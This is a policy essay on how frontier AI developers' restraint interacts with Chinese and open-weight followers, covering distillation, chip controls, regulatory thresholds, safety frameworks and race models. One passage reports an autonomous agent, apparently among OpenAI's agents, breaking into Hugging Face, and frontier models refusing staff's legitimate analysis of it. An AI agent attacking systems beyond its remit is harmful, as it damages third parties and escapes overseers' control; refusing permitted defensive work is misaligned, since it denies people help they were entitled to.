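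After the threats of sanctions, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities on 19 October under a law against the theft of American intellectual property. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) explains that the alleged theft concerned trade secrets related to Google's AI technology, not the distillation of Anthropic's models. China rejected the allegations and a week later proposed rules that would let its commerce ministry ban foreign companies accused of stealing Chinese trade secrets from investing or trading in China.

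### Delays to Chinese models

The best evidence that leaders have delayed a follower's release concerns Z.ai, which planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but did not. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites one person familiar with the matter, who said the delay was "partly" due to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. If so, the case meets the definition of discipline, because Anthropic and OpenAI blocked access to their models and Z.ai will release GLM-5.5 later than it otherwise would. But the model's size may also have contributed to the delay. GLM-5.5 is to have about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind GLM-5.4, and a developer can easily fall behind schedule on a jump of that size.

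Z.ai also released another product that same week, GLM-5.4, which it claims can match models three or four times as large. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, so the safeguards that slowed its development did not stop it from publishing new weights.

The Business Times, citing a source close to Moonshot, reports that the company switched to Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to distil. Meta is a follower by measured capability, but its models were good enough to replace the leaders' as a source of training data. A leader that blocks distillation may therefore achieve little unless the other companies with strong models do the same.

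Chips are a tighter constraint. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to supply Chinese companies with computing from advanced American chips in overseas data centres, above roughly the equivalent of 750 Nvidia H100s. Operators that already provided such services have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, and the department will decide case by case. Moonshot is particularly exposed because it rents most of its computing and prefers overseas providers. If it lost that access entirely, it expects the gap between its major releases would grow from six months to a year or more, and one person familiar with the company estimated that its next flagship model, Kimi K4, would arrive around the middle of 2027.

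Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that efforts against distillation mostly affect post-training, the later stage in which a developer refines a model for particular tasks, and so tend to slow interim releases. He said limits on computing affect pretraining, the long and expensive first stage that a new flagship needs. The distinction does not fully fit the Z.ai case, in which the safeguards reportedly delayed a flagship, but it helps explain why Moonshot could still update K3 in October while it worried about K4.

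The leaders are only partly responsible for the chip rule. Anthropic has campaigned for such controls for years, but so have many members of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how a scandal at Nvidia in November increased support in both parties for stricter enforcement. The government might well have acted without lobbying from AI companies. The rule's effect may also fade, because Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train on its chips. Chan expects the performance gap with American models to widen at first, while China's industry gradually becomes less vulnerable to foreign controls.

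Both pressures delay models regardless of how dangerous they are. A harmless translation model and a skilled hacking model need the same chips, and the chip rule doesn't require a Chinese developer to test either before release. Anthropic argues that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. A delay of a few months still has some value, because software companies can use it to fix weaknesses that the next open-weights model might be used to find.

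### The open-weights letter and Anthropic's reply

Many technology companies objected to the direction of American policy. Microsoft organised *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter dated 24 July 2026 and signed by 235 companies, including Nvidia and Amazon. OpenAI added its name later. The signatories warned that relying on a few closed models would leave everyone exposed if one of them failed, reduce competition and give a handful of companies control of essential technology. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that they also defended distillation as a widely used technique and asked policymakers not to confuse it with theft.

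Some of the signatories sell chips or rent out computing power, so they gain when more developers train and run models. OpenAI's signature is more surprising, because it was trying to stop others from distilling its models. The two positions are compatible if a developer may distil a model only with its owner's permission, but OpenAI then decides through its terms which followers can use the technique.

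Anthropic did not sign. Three days later Amodei responded to reports that US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weights models. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated such a ban and that a ban would do little for safety, since the people most likely to misuse a model are not legitimate American businesses. He called open-weights models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

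Amodei supported three other measures. He wanted the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to prevent smuggling. He also wanted it to act against industrial-scale distillation, which he said could bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. Finally, he supported mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with less capable models exempt.

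Only the testing requirement deals directly with risky releases. Amodei supports the other two measures, which slow Chinese developers, mainly because of military competition with China. He presents reduced misuse as an indirect benefit, since chip controls hamper the training of models outside American jurisdiction. He concedes that testing would need to be global to be effective, which would require the Chinese government's agreement. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too.

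### Pre-release review in the United States

By then the US government had begun to intervene in releases itself. In June Amodei welcomed an executive order from President Trump that gave the government a somewhat larger role in AI. That month the government also restricted Anthropic's Fable 5. By August, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

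This review constrained the leaders far more than the followers, because it applied to the most capable American models, while Moonshot could release K3 in July without Washington's permission. Officials could have forbidden American companies to use K3, but others could still have downloaded it. Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* cites its technology editor's view that governments "can't stop software at the border" and should strengthen their own defences instead.

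The administration was reportedly also planning to test open-weights models as they approached the frontier. Amodei said he was very supportive of the plan, subject to the details. Such tests would apply to followers when their releases start to matter, but a Chinese developer that does not depend on American customers could ignore the results.

Unspecified criteria are a problem for followers too, because a start-up cannot design its model to pass a review without knowing what the government is looking for. A large company with staff in Washington is better placed to find out, so an informal review could favour incumbents more than a published law with clear thresholds would.

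### Amodei's legislative proposals

Amodei had proposed a more formal system in *Policy on the AI Exponential* on 10 June 2026. Anthropic had previously supported laws that mainly require developers to publish their safety practices. Amodei argued that disclosure was no longer enough and compared AI models to aircraft, which regulators inspect before they carry passengers. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of training computation for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas. Amodei also asked for protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

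The proposal would constrain followers directly. An American developer above the threshold would have to pass the tests whether or not it thought them useful. The threshold in the essay depends on computation rather than the developer's revenue or rank. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's summary of the accompanying legislative framework, adds that Congress should override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong.

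On 30 November Amodei published a second set of proposals, containing five principles for federal legislation. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) summarises them. Companies would assess a model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before releasing it commercially. Government agencies or licensed private organisations would test models, and a regulator could ban the release of one that was too dangerous. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, much as bank supervisors do.

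The other two principles are about the pace of development, not release. The law would limit how much AI systems can build their own successors, possibly through a waiting period of 60 to 90 days in which a company could not use a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. A regulator would also set capability levels that no developer could pass without adequate safeguards, though here Amodei would restrict deployment as well as training. Anthropic announced at the same time that it was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

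Some critics consider this too weak. Representative Greg Casar wants a permanent ban on AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei still rejects a complete pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful systems first.

### Regulatory capture and the actual thresholds

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry or its dominant companies shape regulation to serve their own interests. Sacks accused Anthropic of it in 2025. The economic argument is that fixed costs take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. If a mandatory audit and the staff to manage it cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and half of revenue for one that earns $10 million. The larger company can treat the rule as a minor expense, but the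 smaller one may have to stop training its own models.

Amodei answered this charge in an exchange on X with the investor Gavin Baker. He wrote that Anthropic designs its proposals to slow the leaders down and give smaller competitors an advantage, and that California's SB 53 completely exempts companies below $500 million. On federal testing, Anthropic had argued that frontier models should be tested more rigorously than others. If there were a deliberate slowdown, Amodei would prefer that it apply only to the very best models and leave companies free to catch up.

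Most of the thresholds in current laws and public bills support his view. They usually combine revenue with training computation, counted in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps.

| Measure | Status | Training computation | Treatment by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Above 10²⁶ operations | Full duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
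| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect January 2027 | Above 10²⁶ operations | Duties on developers above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Utah HB 286 | Died in the state senate in 2026 | Above 10²⁶ operations | Heaviest duties from $500 million in annual revenue |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House in July 2026 | Above 10²⁶ operations | Duties vary with the developer's size |

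Illinois passed a third state transparency law, SB 315, in early 2026, also with Anthropic's support. One sponsor of the FRONTIER Act said it would apply to only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that a November revision would let more protective state laws stand.

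Amodei overstates one detail. A developer that exceeds SB 53's computation threshold and earns less than $500 million does not have to publish a safety framework, but it must still publish basic information about each new frontier model and report serious safety incidents. The law is still a poor example of regulatory capture, because these duties are light and few companies can afford that much computation without large revenues or rich investors.

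Sacks has a better case against a bill that circulated in Congress in October 2026. He said that Anthropic had written it and that it classed models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the table and equals the one above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

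Renting the chips for a training run of 10²⁵ operations would cost around $14 million, and a run of 10²⁶ would cost around $140 million. These rough estimates assume that an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and sustains 40% of its peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. The smaller run would then take about 7 million chip-hours. The estimates leave out staff and failed experiments, but many well-funded start-ups could afford $14 million. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold also applies to more developers each year, so Sacks's "eventually" is reasonable.

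After the bill leaked, one of Anthropic's senior lobbyists promised to revise it. According to UA.News, the promised changes concerned the relation between federal and state law. They would not necessarily answer Sacks's complaint about the bill's scope, but a revenue exemption like California's largely would. The economist Alex Tabarrok also doubts the capture theory. He argues that capture usually happens slowly and in private, whereas politicians are debating AI rules in public before voters who distrust the industry.

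Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports critics' concern that a slowdown among the largest companies would consolidate those companies' power just as others are trying to catch up. Amodei's version exempts followers, so it would probably have the opposite effect, because the gap would shrink while the leaders waited. The critics' concern makes more sense if a slowdown included every developer and kept them all in their current positions.

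Amodei's defence also raises a problem for anyone who wants the law to discipline followers, because the more completely a law exempts small developers, the less it can constrain their releases. SB 53 covers Amazon and Meta, which far exceed its revenue threshold, if they train large enough models. It requires much less of a start-up with the same model, and almost nothing of one that trains its models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

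Computation is a poor guide to danger because distillation and efficient design both let a developer get more capability from fewer chips. Meta reported about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open model of 2024, which would put it above the threshold Sacks objected to and below the one in the table. DeepSeek's V3, released at the end of that year, activated 37 billion parameters for each word fragment and trained on 14.8 trillion of them. The standard estimate, six times the product of those two numbers, is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek would have been exempt under either threshold, even though V3 was the base for the reasoning model that alarmed American investors a month later. The mandatory tests Amodei proposed in June would have missed it too, unless the regulator set the threshold very low or tested models for dangerous abilities regardless of the computation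 used.

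## The case that followers release what leaders hold back and weaken the leaders' restraint

DeepSeek published the weights of V3 and then of R1, the reasoning model it built on V3, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept the weights of their best models private. People who doubt that leaders discipline followers see this as the normal case. They think followers have reasons to release their models that remain even when leaders are cautious. Those releases also put a leader at a greater disadvantage for holding back, so the leader may be the one to change its release choices.

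### Why followers publish their weights

A developer whose model trails the best ones has trouble selling it as a closed service, because customers who are happy with a closed service can usually buy a better one. Releasing the weights lets it offer something the leaders mostly do not. A hospital or government office can run the model on its own machines, keep its data private, adapt the model to its work and go on using it after a dispute with the supplier. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a policy paper from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, cites figures from Hugging Face, the main site where developers share models, showing that Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads in the year to February 2026 and American ones for 36.5%. Among releases with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of the Chinese models carry one of two very permissive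 licences, compared with 29% of the American ones.

Publishing the weights also lowers prices. Any cloud company can sell access to an open model, and competition among these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of the computing. The developer loses some sales to them. In July 2026 DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens (word fragments) for its V4 Flash model, while the cheapest outside host charged $0.18, according to an Economist article carried by the Hindustan Times. A follower can bear that loss more easily than a leader because the follower would have sold less with a closed model. A company like Alibaba, which also rents out computing, recovers some of the loss when more people run models.

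Outside developers do further work on open models for free. The Manhattan Institute counts 151,448 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen, 2.6 times as many as are derived from all of Meta's models. Some of the largest American open releases of 2026 also started from Chinese models. The think tank attributes part of China's strength in open weights to state subsidies and other government support, so a Chinese follower that publishes its weights may please its government as well as its users. That support could change, since The Economist reported that Chinese officials were considering limits on foreigners' access to the country's models, possibly including downloads.

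Followers have these reasons to release whether or not a leader withholds its own model. If anything, the reasons are stronger when the leader does withhold, because it leaves customers unserved. In 2022, for example, the start-up Stability AI published the image generator Stable Diffusion while OpenAI still limited access to its own. The reasons are weaker for a follower that already has a product people will pay for. Alibaba, for instance, kept Qwen4-Max closed once it had a subscription to sell.

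None of this gives followers a reason to publish dangerous abilities in particular, and most customers want help with code and documents. But the same parameters that make a model good at programming also help it find flaws in software. A follower that publishes them gives away both skills, unless it manages to train out the ability to find flaws in a way that users cannot reverse.

### What older technology races suggest

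Economists have another reason to expect followers to invest heavily in innovation. In 1983 Jennifer Reinganum published a model of a technology race in which the company with the current best product invests less in replacing it than a challenger does. Suppose a leader earns 100 from its present product and a successor would earn 120. The leader gains only 20 by inventing the successor, while a challenger that now earns 10 would gain 110 by inventing it first. Josh Lerner looked for this pattern in a 1997 study of computer disk drive makers, where the company with the highest storage density could take substantial business from its rivals. He found that companies behind the leader tended to innovate more than the leader did.

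I think the same basic incentive applies to AI, where customers can switch models quickly and followers are months behind the leaders.

The rest of the comparison fits AI less well. Reinganum's result assumes that research outcomes are uncertain and that the winner takes most of the market, and other models of such races favour the leader. Companies that are very far behind tend to give up. A follower that gives away a model as good as the best from a few months earlier has not overtaken the leader in the way a successful disk drive maker did, and a Chinese follower may want to race but lack the chips. The research concerns how hard companies work on new products, which for AI means training, so it bears only indirectly on whether a company would hold back a finished model. Its main lesson for a leader is that slowing its own training to set an example could leave its rivals with a strong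 incentive to overtake it.

### Prices and usage in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, the average task in Artificial Analysis's tests cost $0.04 to run with DeepSeek's most capable model, $0.95 with Moonshot's Kimi K3 and $2.75 with Anthropic's Fable. Fable cost almost three times as much as K3 and nearly seventy times as much as DeepSeek's model. Moonshot had not yet published K3's weights, so the K3 figure reflects Moonshot's own price, without competition from other hosts.

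Fable was also the strongest of the three models, so some of the price difference reflects quality. But *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) reports that two research papers from 2025 found open-weight models priced 70% to 90% below closed models of similar capability.

Customers have shifted toward Chinese models on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers send requests to many companies' models. Chinese open-weight models handled 1.2% of its tokens in late 2024 and nearly 30% at their peaks in 2025. In May 2026 customers used the top Chinese developers' models about as much as those of the top American ones. In June their use of the American models rose by two-thirds while their use of the Chinese models tripled, which raised the Chinese share of the two groups' combined tokens from about half to about 64%.

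In June, the US government also tried to withhold Fable from everyone except American citizens, which made the model unavailable worldwide for three weeks. The same month, Z.ai launched GLM-5.2, which The Economist judged better at agentic tasks (multi-step work such as building software) than anything Google then sold. Either event could have moved customers to Chinese models, and the monthly totals cannot separate their effects. K3 played no part because Moonshot did not release it until 16 July.

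Fable's absence is still the closest thing to a test of what happens when a leader's best model leaves the market. Many companies re-examined their dependence on a single supplier and tried open-weight alternatives. Raffi Krikorian, chief technologist at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, called the episode a "shot across the bow". A leader that chose to withhold a model could expect to lose some customers in the same way, though a planned decision would probably alarm them less than a sudden government order.

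The OpenRouter figures probably overstate the threat to leaders. Switching models is easy on the marketplace, so it likely attracts customers who care about price, and a token on a cheap model earns much less than one on Fable. Use of American models also grew quickly that month. A rise in the use of Chinese models is not evidence that any follower released a model earlier or with fewer safeguards because Fable was gone.

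### How financial markets react to open releases

Björkegren looked for signs that investors distinguish between open and closed releases. His sample contains 47 models from late 2022 to 2025, 23 open-weight and 24 closed. He tracked US government bond yields from 15 trading days before each announcement to 15 days after it. He estimated an effect for each day in that window, separately for open and closed releases, and subtracted the general trend in yields. He then added up the daily effects to get the total movement around a typical release of each kind, even where the windows of two releases overlapped.

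Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) after closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 after open ones. The difference of 27 to 30 basis points was statistically significant at the 1% level. The rise after open releases was less certain and sometimes hard to distinguish from the trend. When Björkegren pooled all the releases, the movements roughly cancelled out. Neither the models' performance nor their distance from the frontier explained the pattern, and nor did whether the open models were Chinese.

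The implications for leaders are unclear. Long-term yields can rise because investors expect faster growth, because more companies want to borrow to invest, or because people see less point in saving for a future that may be very rich or catastrophic. Björkegren does not choose between these explanations. He also has to assume that release dates are unrelated to other news that moves bonds, and his sample leaves out Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and Tencent.

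Share prices would be more informative, because managers feel pressure when a rival's release lowers the value of their company. In 2023 and 2024 the shares of Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon did worse around open releases than around closed ones, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. For Google and Amazon, the difference reversed slightly when Björkegren added data from 2025. The comparison excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no publicly traded shares. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost a record $589 billion in market value, which the press attributed to DeepSeek's release of R1 a week earlier. But Nvidia sells chips, so the fall mostly reflected doubts about how much computing AI would need.

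### OpenAI's competitor clause

A leader can write its response to less careful rivals into its own rules. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (revised April 2025), has a clause about competitors under the heading "Marginal risk", meaning the danger a model adds to what already exists. The clause applies when another frontier developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI reasons that such a model could raise the danger to the world so much that OpenAI's own safeguards would achieve less. If the company can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" for that capability.

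OpenAI set three conditions for this change. It must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must announce the change publicly. Finally, it must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

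The conditions would restrain OpenAI more if its rival were careful than if it were careless. If a follower published the weights of a model with High capability, users could remove most of its safeguards, and almost anything OpenAI did would be more protective. The condition on overall risk would also become easier to meet, because a second source of a dangerous ability adds less risk than the first. Each developer could reason this way about its own model, yet the small additions might together make the ability much easier to find and use. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it.

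OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that recommends whether to deploy a model, considers the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. The three conditions do not apply to this judgement, so a follower's release could influence the outcome without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered its requirements.

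Other developers have similar provisions. Google DeepMind warned in the 2025 editions of its framework that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them, and that Google's own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. Meta's February 2025 framework instead based its highest risk levels on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic outcome, so a comparable model from another developer could keep Meta's model below the threshold without any formal exception.

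No developer is publicly known to have invoked such a clause. OpenAI would have had to announce doing so. In its most important decision of 2026, described in *Path to Astra*, it instead placed a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity for the first time and required stronger safeguards for it. This was a weak test of whether OpenAI would use the clause, because the best follower was still well behind Astra at hacking and no careless rival had released an equivalent. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework by then, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, and may change the clause.

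Developers have less conspicuous ways to relax their rules, such as appealing to ambiguous wording, as OpenAI did over GPT-5.3-Codex. A company that can reinterpret a rule has little reason to invoke a clause that requires it to announce and defend a change publicly.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic went further in February 2026 and rewrote its commitment. Its original 2023 policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

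Williams and Freund point out that the commitment had always had an exception. A footnote in the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, broadened the exception considerably. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic promised in that case to press the US government to act.

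The 2026 policy reversed the starting point. Under the old rules Anthropic began with demanding safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. Under the new ones it begins with more modest commitments and adds to them if it has a clear lead or if its rivals are careful too. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as updated that July, two scenarios would oblige it to delay both development and deployment:

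- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a "significant lead".
- **Its rivals are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of that kind. Anthropic must then delay until it matches their overall reduction of risk.

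"Highly capable" means roughly that AI could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or has dramatically accelerated AI progress. The scenarios therefore do not apply to the release of a model that is merely good at hacking.

Followers can affect both scenarios. If one of them is only a few months behind, Anthropic can hardly have clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. If that follower is also careless, Anthropic cannot have strong evidence that all its competitors are safe. A single fast and careless developer would therefore release Anthropic from both obligations, though Anthropic could still choose to pause. It said so explicitly in April 2026 and did so in November, when it delayed the pretraining of its next model.

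Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each developer would prefer everyone to be careful but loses by being careful alone. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those "with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful company could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen". It therefore weakened its promise because of what it expected rivals to do, and no follower had to release anything first.

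It is unclear how much of that expectation concerned followers. Anthropic's nearest competitors are OpenAI and Google, and rivalry among the three would put any one of them at a disadvantage if it paused alone, even without followers. According to Axios, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta who signed the 2026 petition on pacing said no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". American companies and officials also worried that a pause would let China take the lead, since open-weight developers there were catching up. So followers add to the pressure that the leaders already put on each other.

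Williams and Freund came to see the change more favourably. They doubted that Anthropic would have kept the old promise, and thought that a company relying on the exception would be tempted to claim that its model added little risk even when it added a lot. The new policy at least makes that argument more visible. If Anthropic proceeds partly because others are already creating similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report explaining the decision.

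### From DeepSeek's R1 to OpenAI's gpt-oss

DeepSeek's R1 is the clearest case of a follower's release that preceded a change in a leader's release policy. DeepSeek published R1's weights on 20 January 2025. Eleven days later, Sam Altman wrote in a public question-and-answer session that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open models and needed a different strategy, though he said that not all his colleagues agreed and that it was not the company's highest priority. At the end of March, he announced a plan to publish the weights of a language model, which OpenAI had last done with GPT-2 in 2019.

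OpenAI then delayed the release twice. The second time, in July, Altman said OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers tried to find out what a malicious user could do with the larger model. They trained it further to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking. It could browse the web for the biology tasks, and it practised hacking on security puzzles. Even then, it performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had placed below its High threshold. After also comparing it with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, the researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already available in open models but would not advance it substantially.

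That comparison shows how followers can affect a leader's release without any competitor clause. OpenAI judged its model against a baseline that by then included the followers' models, and a stronger baseline makes a given release look less dangerous. Here it made little practical difference because the model was below OpenAI's threshold.

R1 may not have been decisive. Altman said OpenAI had been considering an open model for a long time, Meta had been publishing its Llama models since 2023, and the Trump administration strongly endorsed American open weights in July 2025. But Altman's change of tone came within days of the uproar over R1, and it is hard to believe the timing was a coincidence. OpenAI also gave up only a limited amount. It kept its strongest models closed and delayed the open ones for safety tests while its competitors were already in the market. Government testers later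 found gpt-oss at least as resistant to hijacking as any DeepSeek model they examined, according to the Manhattan Institute, so customers who wanted open weights gained a safer option.

Policymakers are now also pressing leaders to release more open models. The same think tank proposes protecting leaders from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In return, leaders would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation. The think tank's main justification is the success of Chinese open models. If Congress adopted the proposal, followers would have changed the leaders' release practices through legislation.

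### Followers as a check on leaders

The independence that lets followers ignore leaders might also make followers useful when a leader takes risks. The best example is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, when an autonomous agent broke into the company's systems. The agent later turned out to be part of a group of OpenAI's agents. When Hugging Face's staff asked frontier models to help analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff finished the job with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own servers. A follower's open model thus helped outsiders investigate a leader's failure, although an attacker could have used it just as freely.

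Researchers can also study open-weight models without the developer's permission. They can alter the models, examine their internal workings and repeat each other's experiments. Their findings may apply to leaders' models that use similar methods, but researchers cannot use them to tell whether a particular closed model has a hidden flaw or whether its developer skipped a test.

In the episodes of 2026, customers mostly moved from leaders to followers for reasons such as a model being unavailable, too expensive or too ready to refuse. Switching for these reasons hurts cautious developers more than reckless ones. Customers could in theory also punish a reckless leader by switching. A bank might well leave a supplier whose agents had attacked another company, but it would have to believe that the follower was safer, and most followers publish less about their safety than the leaders do.

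Followers also scrutinise the rules that leaders propose. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reported that Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, warned in September 2026 that the leading companies' calls for stricter safety could preserve their lead, which is a version of the regulatory capture argument. Cohere has an obvious interest in saying so, but an official who hears only from leaders would be less likely to notice when a safety rule also keeps competitors out.

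### Why leaders think restraint still buys time

Leaders can accept much of this case and still think it worthwhile to hold a model back. If a follower takes six months to match a dangerous capability, everyone else has six months to prepare. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", in which AI can help people find and fix weaknesses in software before attackers have equally good tools. Anthropic applied the same idea when it initially limited Mythos to a few organisations. On this argument, holding back can be worthwhile even if it doesn't discipline followers, as long as the leader is ahead and gives the right people access first.

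The time helps only to the extent that defenders use it. OpenAI itself points to insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance, and asks governments to set security requirements for developers, companies that host models and companies that build products on them. Requirements for hosts would also cover followers' open models, at least when customers use them through a commercial service, but would not cover people who run the weights privately.

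Leaders also increasingly say that they cannot bear the competitive disadvantage of restraint alone. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) reports that OpenAI's September pause put it at some competitive disadvantage, and that on 30 November the company proposed shared capability thresholds, which no developer could pass without demonstrating adequate safeguards, partly so that cautious companies would not be worse off commercially. A voluntary agreement among the leaders would not bind followers who had not signed it, and it might also be illegal. Lawyers quoted by InfoCom warned that American courts could treat such coordination as an unlawful restriction of output. Amodei has asked the government to consider an exemption, while OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, thinks none is needed.

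How much a delay helps also depends on the danger. Software companies can often fix a flaw within weeks, but defences against a new biological weapon, such as vaccines and better outbreak detection, can take years to build. A leader that is a few months ahead of an open-weight follower cannot provide that much time by itself.

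## What models of competition predict when a leader holds back

The time a leader gains by holding back a release depends on how soon its rivals release something comparable. Economists have modelled this in several ways, and some of the newest models are about AI specifically.

### A large seller and its competitive fringe

An older textbook model describes one large seller and a competitive fringe of many small sellers. The large seller can raise the market price by selling less. Each small seller takes the price as given and decides only how much to offer.

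Suppose that for each dollar the price rises, customers buy d fewer units and the fringe offers s more. When the leader withholds output, the price rises, so some customers stop buying and others switch to the fringe. The fringe replaces s/(s + d) of the output the leader withheld.

In this example, demand is 100 − P, where P is the price, so d is 1. The leader cuts its sales from 40 units to 25. The table compares a fringe that supplies 0.5P with one that supplies 2P. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from AI data.

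| | Fringe supplies 0.5P | Fringe supplies 2P |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Rises from 40 to 50 | Rises from 20 to 25 |
| Fringe sales | Rise from 20 to 25 | Rise from 40 to 50 |
| Total sales | Fall from 60 to 50 | Fall from 80 to 75 |
| Part of the leader's cut that the fringe replaces | One third | Two thirds |

Open weights raise s because, when the price rises, outside companies that host a published model can expand without asking its developer, until they run short of chips. The developer of a closed model has to add the capacity itself. A leader should therefore expect open-weight followers to replace more of what it withholds than closed ones would. The fringe's revenue also rises from 800 to 1,250 in both columns, and followers could spend the difference on their next models.

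The capability lag limits this result, because a fringe can replace only what it can make. If a leader withholds a hacking skill that no follower has, s is zero for that skill until a follower matches it, but followers can supply ordinary coding help immediately. A leader that withholds a whole model to contain one dangerous skill therefore loses the ordinary business at once, while the skill stays scarce for the length of the lag.

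In this economic model, a leader shrinks the fringe by selling more. If it raised its output from 25 units back to 40, the price would fall and the followers would lose the sales they gained when it held back. A leader that wanted to keep customers away from careless followers might therefore do better by releasing a cheap, well-safeguarded AI model than by releasing nothing. But the fringe responds only to price, so we can't use the economic model to predict whether followers would copy a leader's safeguards.

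### More competitors and more information

The best-known formal model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

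A team receives a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team receives 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards rivals, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. With n teams, each chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), capped at 1. A team benefits from its own safety only when it wins, which is less likely with more teams, but safety slows it down just as much however many there are. If μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 67% with three.

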